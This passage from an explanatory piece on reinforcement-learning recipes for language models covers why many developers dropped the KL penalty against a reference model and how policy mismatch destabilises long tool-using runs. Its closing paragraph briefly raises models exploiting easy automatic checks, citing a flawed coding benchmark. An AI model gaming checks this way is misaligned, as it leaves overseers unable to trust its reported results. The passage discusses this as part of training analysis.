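Many developers have stopped penalizing divergence from a fixed reference model. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, both from 2025, among the recipes that dropped the penalty. They say recent work on automatically checked rewards generally dropped it to let models move further from the base model. According to Lambert, GLM-5's developers removed it in 2026 "to accelerate RL improvement". TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, also sets β to 0. Its developers, who include Lambert, found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but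 lowered the reward.

Accounts differ on whether Kimi K2 was trained with a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues say it kept one for stability, whereas Lambert says the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. They may disagree about whether a penalty for moving away from a very recent policy counts as a KL penalty. Among recipes from 2025, R1-Zero kept a very small penalty and regularly reset the reference model. The code library open-instruct still includes a fixed β of 0.05, although a public run that used the library to train an Olmo 2 model set β to 0.

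Lambert gives two reasons for the change. Automatic checks are much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models, so there is less need for a penalty. In long tasks with many tool calls, the more urgent problem is a mismatch between the policy that generated the samples and the policy being trained. The samples may come from a slightly older version, and the generation software and training software can assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens. In TMax, instability grew after ten turns and was absent below five. Several new recipes therefore ignore tokens on which the two policies disagree too much.

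That safeguard limits how far the policy moves in each update but not over the whole run, much like resetting the reference at every step. On-policy training may still favor solutions near the starting model, as *RL's Razor* argues. But the argument that automatic checks need less protection holds only when the checks are hard to exploit, and those in the flawed coding benchmark were easy to exploit.
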